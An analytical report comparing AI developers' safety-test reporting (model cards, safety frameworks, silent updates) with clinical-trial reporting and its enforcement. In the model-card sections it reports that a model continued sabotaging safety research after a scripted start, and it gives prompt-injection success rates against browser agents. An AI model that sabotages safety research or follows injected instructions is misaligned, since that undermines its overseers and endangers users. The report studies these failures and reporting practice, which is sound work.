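The case for reporting results separately is strongest at present for attack type, because hiding the request in a writing task nearly doubled the unsafe rate, or raised it further, for every model that Li, Huang and colleagues tested. Harm category comes next, since all 20 models Contreras tested did badly in the same area. The difference between Chinese and English was small, but two languages are too few to show whether that holds for others.

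None of these studies broke down the results by users' age or demographic group, so the question is still open for groups of people. A useful experiment would send a model the same requests with and without signs that the user is 14, or belongs to a particular ethnic or religious group, and count the harmful responses to each version. Because the requests would otherwise be identical, even a fairly small difference would be hard to attribute to the mix of requests.

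## Whether changes in AI safety reporting favour the developer

A developer could make a model look safer by choosing a lenient grader, an easier mix of requests or a favourable subgroup. It is harder to establish whether developers do this, because hardly anyone outside an AI company has a dated list of the tests the company planned to run. Mathieu and colleagues had that kind of record for clinical trials, so they could compare each trial's registry entry with its article and count the switched outcomes that favoured a significant result.

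The existing evidence concerns four different practices: publishing no safety results, dropping or changing a metric, reporting a bad result but playing it down, and quietly changing what the developer had promised to test. Evidence of one is not evidence of the others. For example, a developer that publishes no results cannot be choosing its most flattering figures.

### Models without published safety results

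The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese AI companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters story. Nine of the 31 had a result at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

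The count gives every release equal weight and goes back to 2021. If the companies published results mainly for their most capable models, the 3.6% would make their record look worse than it is. But missing results were also common in a smaller, more important group of companies. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (July 2025) found that only three of the seven companies it graded (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive tests for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

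None of this shows that bad results are less likely to be reported than good ones. Turner and colleagues could show this for antidepressants because the FDA's files contained the results of unpublished trials. Nobody has such a file for AI models. The Chinese companies may have tested their models privately and found nothing alarming, or they may not have tested at all.

Developers sometimes publish safety reports only after releasing the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model, but Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that it still had no model card on April 9. Google had promised at the White House in 2023 to publish a report for every major release that advanced the state of the art. It told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming".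 Google later published the report, which Reed and colleagues scored against STREAM. OpenAI had also published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after the launch. Even if a late card is complete and accurate, customers have only the capability scores to judge the model by until it appears.

The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro was about which system a card covers. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking together on March 5, 2026, with a system card only for the Thinking version. Critics complained that OpenAI had released what was probably the world's best model for some dangerous tasks without any public safety tests, and that it had done the same with GPT-5.2 Pro. They then corrected themselves, noting that other people had raised the issue as early as o3-pro in 2025 and that the Pro versions are probably not separate models. The Pro versions seem to run the ordinary model several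 times and pick the best answer. OpenAI had referred readers of the o3-pro announcement to the o3 card for that reason.

The correction only partly answers the complaint. In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI called tests of the ordinary version "strong proxies" for the Pro version, but it still ran its biological tests on the Pro version because the extra computation can raise scores and GPT-5 was close to a risk threshold. OpenAI may have privately run biological tests on GPT-5.4 Pro too, but readers of the GPT-5.4 card cannot tell.

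### One metric through several model cards

Dropped and changed metrics are easier to study because anyone can compare a developer's successive model cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 reports a harmless response rate for single harmful requests, and this rate was still the main figure of its kind in 2026. Anthropic published other cards between the three in this table, so it may have introduced some of the changes earlier than the table shows.

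| Model card | Harmless response rate | Changes to the test or the figure | Did Anthropic disclose them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 98.43% | Starting point: an average of runs with and without extended thinking | – |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 96.94% on the API, 98.51% on claude.ai | New violence prompts that focus on planning attacks; results with thinking only for Fable, but averages for models that can also run without it; a separate figure for claude.ai | Yes |
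| Claude Fable 5.1, later in 2026 | 94.67% on the API, 99.53% on claude.ai | A broader test of influence operations that counts partial help as harmful | Yes |

The reported failure rate on the API more than tripled, from 1.57% to 5.33%. The models may have become less safe, the tests may have become harder, or both. Readers can still compare models within one card, because Anthropic reruns older models on the new version of the test. In June 2026, for example, Fable 5 scored half a point below Claude Opus 4.8.

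Even that comparison may slightly favour Fable 5, because it sets Fable 5's thinking-only result against an average for Opus 4.8. Opus 4 had scored 98.94% with extended thinking and 97.92% without it, so if newer models behave similarly, the advantage is about half a point. Anthropic explained the rule but not its likely effect. Under many of the card's tables, it also repeats that older models' results differ from earlier cards "due to routine evaluation updates", which doesn't tell readers what changed.

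The changes in the table mostly made the test harder, and Anthropic published the lower scores. When trial teams switch outcomes, the opposite usually happens. Other changes are harder to judge. Anthropic disclosed in a footnote to the June card that it had stopped reporting the part of a prompt injection benchmark in which the user is the attacker, because the section was about instructions hidden by third parties. The reason is sensible, but readers can't check whether the missing scores had got worse.

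The same card gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 100 attempts. By October, Anthropic (2026) was using a different benchmark in its public summaries and counting success within 15 attempts. Allowing fewer attempts lowers the attacker's success rate, while stronger attacks raise it, so the published figures do not show which way the change affected the result. Anthropic had warned in June that its models were close to the best possible score on the old benchmark.

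Those summaries, in Anthropic's Transparency Hub, also stress different metrics for different models. The one for Claude Sonnet 5.5 begins with political even-handedness, where the model's API score rose from 86.2% to 97.9%. The one for Claude Haiku 5.5 includes several tests of agents, on which it did far better than its predecessor. These choices resemble promoting a secondary outcome because it came out well. But the summary for Claude Opus 5.5 begins with disordered eating, where the new model did slightly worse than the old one on the API (95.64% against 96.89%). Each summary also refers readers to the full card. Anthropic could avoid suspicion of selective reporting by using the same few metrics for every model.

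OpenAI's tests of harmful requests are harder to follow across its cards for GPT-5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra because the company moved from a saturated set of requests to more difficult ones and changed its methods. It disclosed these changes and cautioned against comparing scores between cards, but a reader with all three still cannot tell whether its models have become more or less likely to help with harmful requests.

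The changes to both metrics were disclosed and generally made the tests harder, but they broke the continuity between earlier and later results. The two companies involved are among the more open developers, and these metrics provide no evidence about what happened to tests that were never reported in a model card.

The clearest case of hidden selection concerns capability scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of private testing on Chatbot Arena, counted 27 private variants that Meta tested there before releasing Llama 4. Outsiders could learn this because a third party ran the leaderboard and had records of every variant. If a developer did the same with an internal safety test, no third party would have those records.

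### Bad results beneath a reassuring summary

Medical researchers call it "spin" when authors report a disappointing result accurately but describe it in a way that makes the treatment sound better. Boutron and colleagues found in 2010 that, among 72 trials with no significant effect on the primary outcome, 58% of abstracts had spin in their conclusions.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. The researchers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They found that Mythos 5 had got worse on sabotage of safety research, prompt injection and self-harm, and that Anthropic had disclosed this "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". They also found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and credited Anthropic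 with disclosing more than its competitors in some respects.

The card's executive summary is two pages long, so it is easy to compare with the results behind it. This table covers Simula's three examples and adds one that its article does not mention:

| Result in the body of the card | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | In the executive summary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate handling of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, on the API | 70% | 61% | 54% | Yes, as "some regressions" |
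| Successful prompt injections in a web browser, no safeguards | 5.9% | 31.5% | 29.7% | No mention of browsers |
| The same, with the safeguards then in use | 2.0% | 0.5% | 6.5% | No mention of browsers |
| Continued sabotage of safety research after a scripted start | 2% | 1% | 14% | No |
| Refusal of harmful requests to a coding agent | 95.4% | 95.2% | 90.3% | No |

The self-harm example does not support Simula's charge, because Anthropic acknowledged the regressions in its summary. The fall from Mythos Preview may also be due to chance. Each figure has a margin of error of 13 or 14 points, and if those are 95% intervals, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

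Simula's criticism is stronger on prompt injection. In the card's summary, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to the two earlier models and highlighted its record low score on an outside benchmark. The summary left out browser use, where attackers succeeded against Mythos 5 five times as often as against Mythos Preview. With the safeguards then in use, they succeeded 13 times as often as against Opus 4.8. Anthropic had already built updated safeguards that stopped every attack in the test, but it was still planning to deploy them. These details appear in the card almost a hundred pages after the summary.

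The sabotage example shows that critics can overstate results too. Simula writes that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely to compromise safety research than older versions. The ratio is right, but it comes from a test in which the UK AI Security Institute wrote the first part of the sabotage and checked whether the model continued it. Simula's article omits this condition. When the models started from scratch, Mythos 5 never sabotaged the research. On the other hand, Anthropic calls the model "somewhat more vulnerable" to such scripted openings in its list of key findings, which is a mild description of an increase from 2% to 14%. The institute called the increase "noteworthy", and Anthropic printed the institute's conclusions at length.

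Anthropic used similarly gentle wording for the coding agent, saying that it complied with malicious requests "slightly more frequently" than before. The compliance rate had doubled, from 4.8% for Opus 4.8 to 9.8%. The test has only 61 requests, each repeated ten times, so a few requests could account for the difference.

Three of the four regressions are therefore missing from the summary, which looks like spin. But the summary also mentions reckless actions, reasoning that is harder to read and signs that the model suspects it is being tested, which a company would leave out if it only wanted to reassure readers. Somebody also went looking for these four regressions, so to measure spin properly, a researcher would have to list every result that got better or worse and check which ones the summary includes.

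This kind of check works only for results that appear in the body of the card. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI makes the final decision on which outside results appear there.

### Quiet changes to promised tests

The best evidence of bias concerns developers' promises about testing. The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they will test for, the thresholds that would worry them and what they will do if a model crosses one. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' frameworks, and each developer's own account of its revisions, such as a changelog or an announcement.

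Seven of the developers had published at least two versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. He counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result. He then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn about each change.

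Under his strict rule, the account had to identify the commitment, or at least its class, and make clear how it had changed. Under the lenient rule, naming the commitment or its class was enough. Four of the pairs, all from xAI, had no account, so the disclosure rates cover the other eight.

| Finding | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes not fully identified (strict rule) | 252 of 392 | 64% |
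| Material changes not identified even by class (lenient rule) | 118 of 392 | 30% |
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them, all twelve pairs | 230 of 306 | 75% |
| Weakenings not fully identified | 130 of 187 | 70% |
| Strengthenings not fully identified | 28 of 54 | 52% |

Some of the changes directly affect safety metrics. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as substantially accelerating AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The next version dropped the doubling and compared progress only with "historical rates", while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". Without a number in the threshold, a developer can more easily conclude that a model has not crossed it. OpenAI had committed to keep enabling research and access by outsiders and governments. The next version kept only a discretionary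 clause about outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned this change.

The 75% figure covers only changes to existing commitments. The developers also added 173 new ones, a third of them in a single revision by Meta. If these additions count as changes, the share of weakenings falls to about 48%. Some additions probably replaced commitments that the developer had removed, so neither figure is clearly right. But saying that three quarters of changes weaken a commitment would misrepresent how the frameworks as a whole have developed.

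The 64% also depends on how finely Zhu divided the text. When he counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Both rates exclude five revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit. But Anthropic published no such copy for its largest revision, to version 3.0 of its policy, in which 58 of the 86 material changes were silent under the strict rule.

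The gap between weakenings and strengthenings matters most for judging bias. Zhu's test gives a p-value of 0.022, but it treats every change as independent, even though one person or team may have written up all the changes in a revision. Comparing within each pair partly avoids this problem. Weakenings were silent more often in seven of the eight pairs, and a fair coin would give seven or more heads in eight throws about 3.5% of the time. This is reasonably good evidence of a pattern, though the margin in one pair was only two percentage points.

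The coding warrants more caution. A Claude model first coded the 710 rows, and the only person who checked the results was Zhu, who had also written the codebook and formed the hypothesis. The second coders were other Claude models, so Anthropic's models helped assess Anthropic's own framework. They agreed well with Zhu on which changes were material, but less well on whether an account had fully or only partly identified a change, which is the difference between the strict and lenient rates. On a sample of 50 rows, they put the strict rate at 52% and 55%, against Zhu's 58%. Errors of that size would not overturn the main finding, but an independent human coder should repeat the work.

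Zhu's study shows that developers are quieter about weakening their promises than about strengthening them, but he draws no conclusion about motive. The people who write a changelog may be proud of the new commitments, and a developer may have a good reason to loosen an old one. The study also left out model cards, so it remains open whether developers treat their test results the same way.

### Bad news that developers published anyway

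Anthropic kept publishing results from its test of harmful requests to a coding agent as the scores fell, which suggests that it did not drop this metric when it looked bad. Opus 4.8 refused 95.2% of the 61 requests and Mythos 5 refused 90.3%. Later scores were 88.5% for Mythos 5.1 and 81.0% for Opus 5.5. The grading may have changed between the earlier and later scores, but Anthropic would still have had a reason to stop publishing a falling score.

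Developers also correct their cards in public. In September 2025, Anthropic replaced wrong figures for a test with impossible coding tasks in the Opus 4 card. It had published the right figures four weeks earlier in the card for the next model. OpenAI corrected the Astra card within a month of its release.

For 16 days, the executive summary of the Mythos 5 card rated alignment risk "low" while the body rated it "very low", a discrepancy that did not favour Anthropic. Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on June 25, 2026. In August, it raised the rating to "low", and it attributes the increase to uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

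For the same card, Anthropic took the unusual step of giving Claude Mythos Preview access to many internal discussion channels and asking it whether the draft chapter on alignment left out anything important. The model judged the chapter fair and found that it included every substantive concern from the internal record. It added that the chapter did not cover every problem staff had found and fixed during development, and that staff had expected some of the regressions because of decisions the chapter did not explain. Anthropic thought the review was a little too positive. A company's own model is not an independent auditor, but it was right to compare what staff knew with what the card reported.

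Examples like these prove only that developers do not hide all their unfavourable results. The Danish trial investigators also published many non-significant outcomes, but they reported them in full less often than significant ones. Chan and colleagues could detect this only by counting both kinds of outcome.

### Counting what appears and what does not

Auditors could do the same count for AI by comparing all the tests a developer had planned or previously reported with all those in its next model card. Outsiders could start with the previously reported tests, because they can identify these from old model cards alone. For each test, they would record whether the developer had repeated, changed or dropped it, whether the new card disclosed this, and whether the summary included the result.

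Planned tests that never reached any card are harder to identify. Auditors would need registered plans or the logs of the developer's testing software, which METR's staff at Anthropic or the assessors embedded at OpenAI might be able to get. Auditors should also run the dropped tests on the new model. If the model does worse on them than on the tests the developer kept, that would be strong evidence of selection. If it does about as well, the developer probably dropped the tests for the reasons it gave.

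The main result would be a ratio like the one Chan and colleagues calculated, comparing how often developers fully report improvements with how often they fully report regressions. If developers fully report 90% of improvements and 75% of regressions, an audit would need about 100 results of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A long system card contains dozens of results, but reporting decisions within one card are likely to be similar, so the sample should come from many cards and several companies.

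At least two people should classify the results independently, without seeing whether each one was an improvement or a regression. They should also register their definition of full reporting before they open the first model card.

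## Whether reporting rules work without enforcement

An audit may show that a developer left a bad result out of its model card, but somebody still has to get the card corrected. Medicine has relied on journal editors, regulators and public pressure for such corrections, with very different results.

### Five journals that endorsed CONSORT

The COMPare team (Goldacre and colleagues) also recorded how journals behaved. They chose five leading medical journals from CONSORT's public list of endorsers and checked all 67 trials that these journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each article with a protocol dated before the trial began or, if they could not find one, with the registry entry. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article disclosed the change. They sent the journal a correction letter for each article that failed the check.

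| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 31% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 72% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 70% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 65% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 47% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
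| All five | 67 | 74 of 97 (76%) | 55% | 5.4 | 23 of 58 |

The *BMJ* and *Annals* put the letters correcting the trial reports online straight away. *The Lancet* took 150 days on average to publish them, so anyone who read a trial when it was new would have missed the letter.

The editors gave various reasons for not acting. The *New England Journal*'s editors wrote that they "do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT", although the journal was on the list. They added that readers could compare the article with the protocol and registry themselves, which took the COMPare team one to seven hours per trial. *JAMA*'s editors regarded errors in registry entries as a problem for the people who run the registries. The *Annals* editors wrote that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship" and objected that plans often need to change, though CONSORT already allows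 changes that authors disclose.

Some editors also disputed the team's accuracy. The *New England Journal* told reporters that it had found six errors in the assessment of one trial. Goldacre and colleagues reject all six. At least one seems to rest on a misreading, in which the editors confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. The team knows of two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies it recorded.

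COMPare shows that a journal's endorsement of CONSORT was a poor guide to whether its articles complied. The *New England Journal*, which disavowed the standard, had the best record on primary outcomes. Pre-trial protocols were public for 19 of its 22 trials, compared with 10 of the 45 in the other four journals. Public protocols may make authors more likely to report the outcomes they planned, or the journal may simply attract better-run trials. The study had no comparison group of non-endorsing journals, so endorsement may still improve compliance somewhat.

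A later study, *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* (Pellat, Boutron and Ravaud, 2022), found similar problems among 101 trials published between 2018 and 2021. In 23 of them, the researchers switched a primary outcome and did not mention it in the article. Only 13 trials fully reported harms, and 39 reported nothing on them. These figures are a reason to doubt that AI developers will follow a voluntary standard such as STREAM just because they have endorsed it.

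### Legal duties and unused fines

US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion. In spring 2026, the FDA estimated that 29.6% of the trials that were very likely covered by the law and past their deadline had no results there. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5%.

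*Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* puts the maximum fine at $14,724 per study per day, or about $5.4 million for a trial that is a year late. But the FDA had not fined anyone by May 2026, TranspariMED reports. It had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021, according to The FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list shows no penalty for any of those eight. The agency also refused a petition to impose fines, citing its discretion, though it agreed to publish its preliminary notices (Citeline, *Clinical Trial Reporting*). In October, it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies (Russo 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

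TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, blames much of this on how the law was drafted. FDA staff have to search the files on each trial to find out whether the law covers it. This is also why the two estimates of missing results differ. A reporting duty for AI would be much easier to enforce if outsiders could tell from public facts which models it covers and when each report is due.

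Sponsors also missed the deadline for more than half of the trials due under a newer European law. Since 2022, the law has required them to post results within 12 months on a register called CTIS. In *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, Bruckner describes his team's study of the first 234 trials to fall due. Sponsors reported 116 on time and 20 late, and posted no substantive results for the other 98.

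The team also found 47 supposed results files that lacked data on a primary outcome, the number of participants, or both. From some files, it could not tell whether the trial had recruited any patients. Bruckner thinks sponsors could upload any PDF because regulators never opened the files. Regulators who checked only whether an AI developer had published a safety report would also accept reports without results, because many safety sections on Hugging Face contain only general warnings.

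### Reminders and public trackers

Measures short of enforcement seem to help. *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* cites a randomised trial by Maruani and colleagues, who emailed investigators to remind them that they had to post results. Six months later, results were available for 24% of the trials whose investigators had received a reminder and 14% of the others. This is good evidence that reminders work, but even with them, 76% of trials still had no results available.

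The FDA tried something similar on March 30, 2026, when it wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. It used automated email because reviewing each case takes far more staff time. TranspariMED, which had recommended the approach, expects hundreds of missing results to appear. The law professor Christopher Morten, who led the petition for fines, worries that the messages may be "more symbolic than substantive". European regulators have added email reminders and plan to publish the number of trials with results by the end of 2026, according to EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026).

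Public pressure had its strongest success in the UK. A public website, the EU Trials Tracker, showed which sponsors had overdue clinical trial results. In January 2019, a parliamentary committee wrote to UK universities and told them to comply with the reporting rules by that summer (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, 2022, *Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities*). By May 2021, the most active non-commercial sponsors in the UK had reported 94% of their due results on the European register, compared with 58% for their counterparts in Germany.

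Nobody knows how much of the rise in European reporting the tracker caused by itself. *Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers* attributes the rise to the legal duty, the tracker, academic campaigns and media attention together. The US also has a tracker, the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which ranks sponsors and shows the fines the government could have imposed beside the amount it has claimed. Yet at least a fifth of the results due there are still missing. A plausible explanation is that UK universities had to answer to a committee that was reading the tracker, while US sponsors had little reason to think anyone with power over them was reading theirs.

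### What AI law asks for

Three sets of rules now cover safety results for the most capable AI models. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments agreed when the governor signed it in December 2025 made it similar to California's law.

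| | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics fixed before testing? | No, but the developer's safety framework must define levels of risk | No, but the framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds | Broadly as in California |
| All results? | All that are relevant to systemic risks | A summary of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | Broadly as in California |
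| List of changes? | A changelog that explains how and why the framework changed | A justification within 30 days of a material change to the framework | Broadly as in California |
| Who sees the results? | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions; a new state office oversees developers |
| Maximum penalty for false or misleading information | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

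The EU Code comes closest to requiring full results. A developer that signs it must send the AI Office a safety and security report before putting a model on the market. The developer must explain in the report how it ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. Random sampling prevents the developer from choosing the most flattering examples. But the developer only has to publish a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Code also has a separate model documentation form, which mostly covers things like architecture, training data and intended use. Developers give this form to companies that build on the model and, on request, to regulators.

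California's law gives the public more direct access, but to much less detail. A large developer can meet the reporting duty with an ordinary system card that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk means roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars of damage. The duty therefore mostly does not cover the self-harm results, refusal rates for everyday requests and comparisons between languages discussed in earlier sections.

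None of these rules requires a developer to name a primary metric before testing, which makes selective reporting hard to punish. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that ran ten tests and summarised the best three would have published nothing false. A prosecutor could argue that the selection was misleading, but without a dated plan or a list of tests, would struggle to prove that the developer had left any results out.

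The penalties also differ. California's rules for large developers apply above $500 million in annual revenue, and at that size a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue. The EU's maximum fine is at least 15 times as high. The European Commission could impose such fines under the AI Act only from August 2026, so neither law has had much time to build an enforcement record.

The duties to explain changes concern the safety framework more than the test results. Zhu found that developers' accounts of their changes do not fully identify most of them, and notes that neither the EU nor California requires these accounts to identify each changed commitment. California also does not define "material modification". Anthropic publishes an itemised changelog for its Frontier Compliance Framework, which uses language close to California's law. The changelog describes four versions, but Anthropic has removed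 the first three from its website, so readers cannot check the changelog against the earlier texts.

### A correct card for a different system

Regulators who verify every figure in a model card may still know little about the system people are using, because developers often update a model after release and can also change the system prompt, the safety filters or the rules for choosing which model answers a request. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined whether outsiders can tell if the system on offer is still the one described in the safety report. They used public documents and ordinary API access to score nine companies that sell access to their own models through an API.

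| What the provider does | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or versioned model names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Publishes which exact version each general model name currently points to | 2 |
| Names the exact version it evaluated, in a form that users can call | 1 (Anthropic, in part) |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the model served is the one evaluated | 0 |

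OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives safety results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Programmers request dated versions through the API, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card does not specify which of these produced the results. Anthropic does better because it uses fixed identifiers and stated that it had run the Claude Opus 4.7 evaluations on the final version. But some of its dangerous-capability scores are the highest across several internal versions, and users still have to trust Anthropic about which version the API is running.

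A model can also change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Cloud companies can also alter how a model behaves. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not have, so the same model may behave differently on the two services.

Small changes of this kind can greatly affect failure rates. Fable 5.1, for example, failed about 11 times as often on the API without a system prompt as on claude.ai with one. Suppose a developer publishes the lower figure and later shortens the system prompt to save money. The model card still accurately records the test, and the model has not changed, but the card now greatly understates how often users get harmful responses.

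Abraham and Bucknall show that outsiders could not rule out frequent secret changes of this kind, but they do not show that providers often make them. One of them did all the scoring, although the other checked the evidence behind the scores. They also had limited access to Meta's API.

Part of the gap would be easy to close. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, though users must still trust it to run the version it names. A developer could at least print such an identifier in its model card, along with the versions of the system prompt and filters. Abraham and Bucknall also propose that developers log every change to these components, update their documentation when behaviour drifts, and repeat the full evaluation after a large change in capability or refusals.

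Outsiders could then check for drift. If a card reports a 5% failure rate from a very large test and the rate has since doubled to 10%, an outsider who sends 200 requests drawn from the same pool has about an 80% chance of detecting the change. A third party would have to hold the pool. Terms of service are another obstacle, because six of the nine providers either ban benchmarking or have broad clauses against competing products that could cover it. Abraham and Bucknall recommend a legal exemption for good-faith testing in the public interest.

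### Regulators, auditors, buyers and trackers

A regulator has the strongest powers, because it can demand unpublished results and fine a company that refuses. The FDA's record suggests that large discretionary fines do little to deter companies if the regulator never imposes them. A modest daily charge that begins automatically when a report is overdue would probably work better. But it would only address missing reports, because someone has to read a report to judge its quality.

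Auditors can do that reading. The COMPare team needed no special access and made few known errors, but it could not force anyone to correct an article. The journals issued formal corrections to only two of the 58 trial reports, and one of those concerned a data-sharing statement, not the outcomes. The team also dropped its plans to continue because of the workload and because journals rejected letters it had sent. An auditor of AI safety metrics would also need the developer's logs, which embedded evaluators might be able to get.

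Buyers could refuse to use a model unless its developer published a dated test plan and a list of every safety test. The nearest precedent is in medicine, where leading journals began rejecting unregistered trials in 2005. Goldacre and colleagues consider this the main reason that registration spread. But journals enforced the part that was easiest to check. Of the 101 colorectal cancer trials that Pellat and colleagues studied, 90 gave a registration number, but 49 were registered only after they had begun. A government department that buys AI models would have to check the plans' dates and contents too. It would also need a realistic alternative supplier, or the developer could ignore the condition.

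A public tracker is the cheapest option, and anyone can start one. It could list each release, the date of its model card, and every test dropped without explanation since the previous card. It cannot reveal tests that never appeared in a card, and a company with loyal customers may not care about its ranking. Trackers therefore seem most useful for supplying cases to people with more power, as in the UK. An AI regulator with a small staff could use one to decide which developers to question first, then ask auditors to examine the answers.

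### Finding out what works

The obvious way to test whether a reporting rule works is to audit developers' disclosures before and after it takes effect. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, would be a poor test because most of the developers it covers already face similar rules in California, so finding no change would reveal little about whether such laws work. A new duty to list every safety test would be much more informative, since hardly any developer does this now.

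Auditors would need to save model cards for about a year before the duty began, because developers can edit them later. They would also need a comparison group, such as developers just below the size at which the law applies. Suppose the share of earlier tests that developers repeat or openly retire rises from 60% to 80% among covered developers and from 50% to 60% among the others. The estimated effect of the law is then 20 − 10 = 10 percentage points.

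Comparing covered developers with others could be informative even with few companies. There are 252 ways to choose which five of ten developers are covered. If coverage were assigned at random and had no effect, the chance that all five covered developers would improve more than every other developer would be 1 in 252. However, the law would not assign coverage at random, and large developers might have improved anyway as public attention grew.

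An experiment with reminders would give a clearer answer and could start without a new law. A tracker's staff could collect several hundred gaps in published model cards, such as missing confidence intervals or unexplained missing tests, and write to the developers about a random half of them. If the effect were as large as in the trial by Maruani and colleagues (24% against 14%), about 240 gaps in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. STREAM's analysts found around ten gaps per test in some reports, so a few dozen cards would probably contain enough gaps.

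A developer that receives a letter about one gap may also fix others in the same card, which would make the reminders look less effective than they are. Randomising whole cards would reduce this problem but require more cards. To test a stronger measure, a regulator could add a deadline and a fine to a random half of the letters. In either test, people who do not know which gaps prompted a letter should judge the corrections, and they should count a gap as closed only if the missing information is there. Otherwise, developers could get credit for deficient corrections, similar to Europe's 47 deficient results files.
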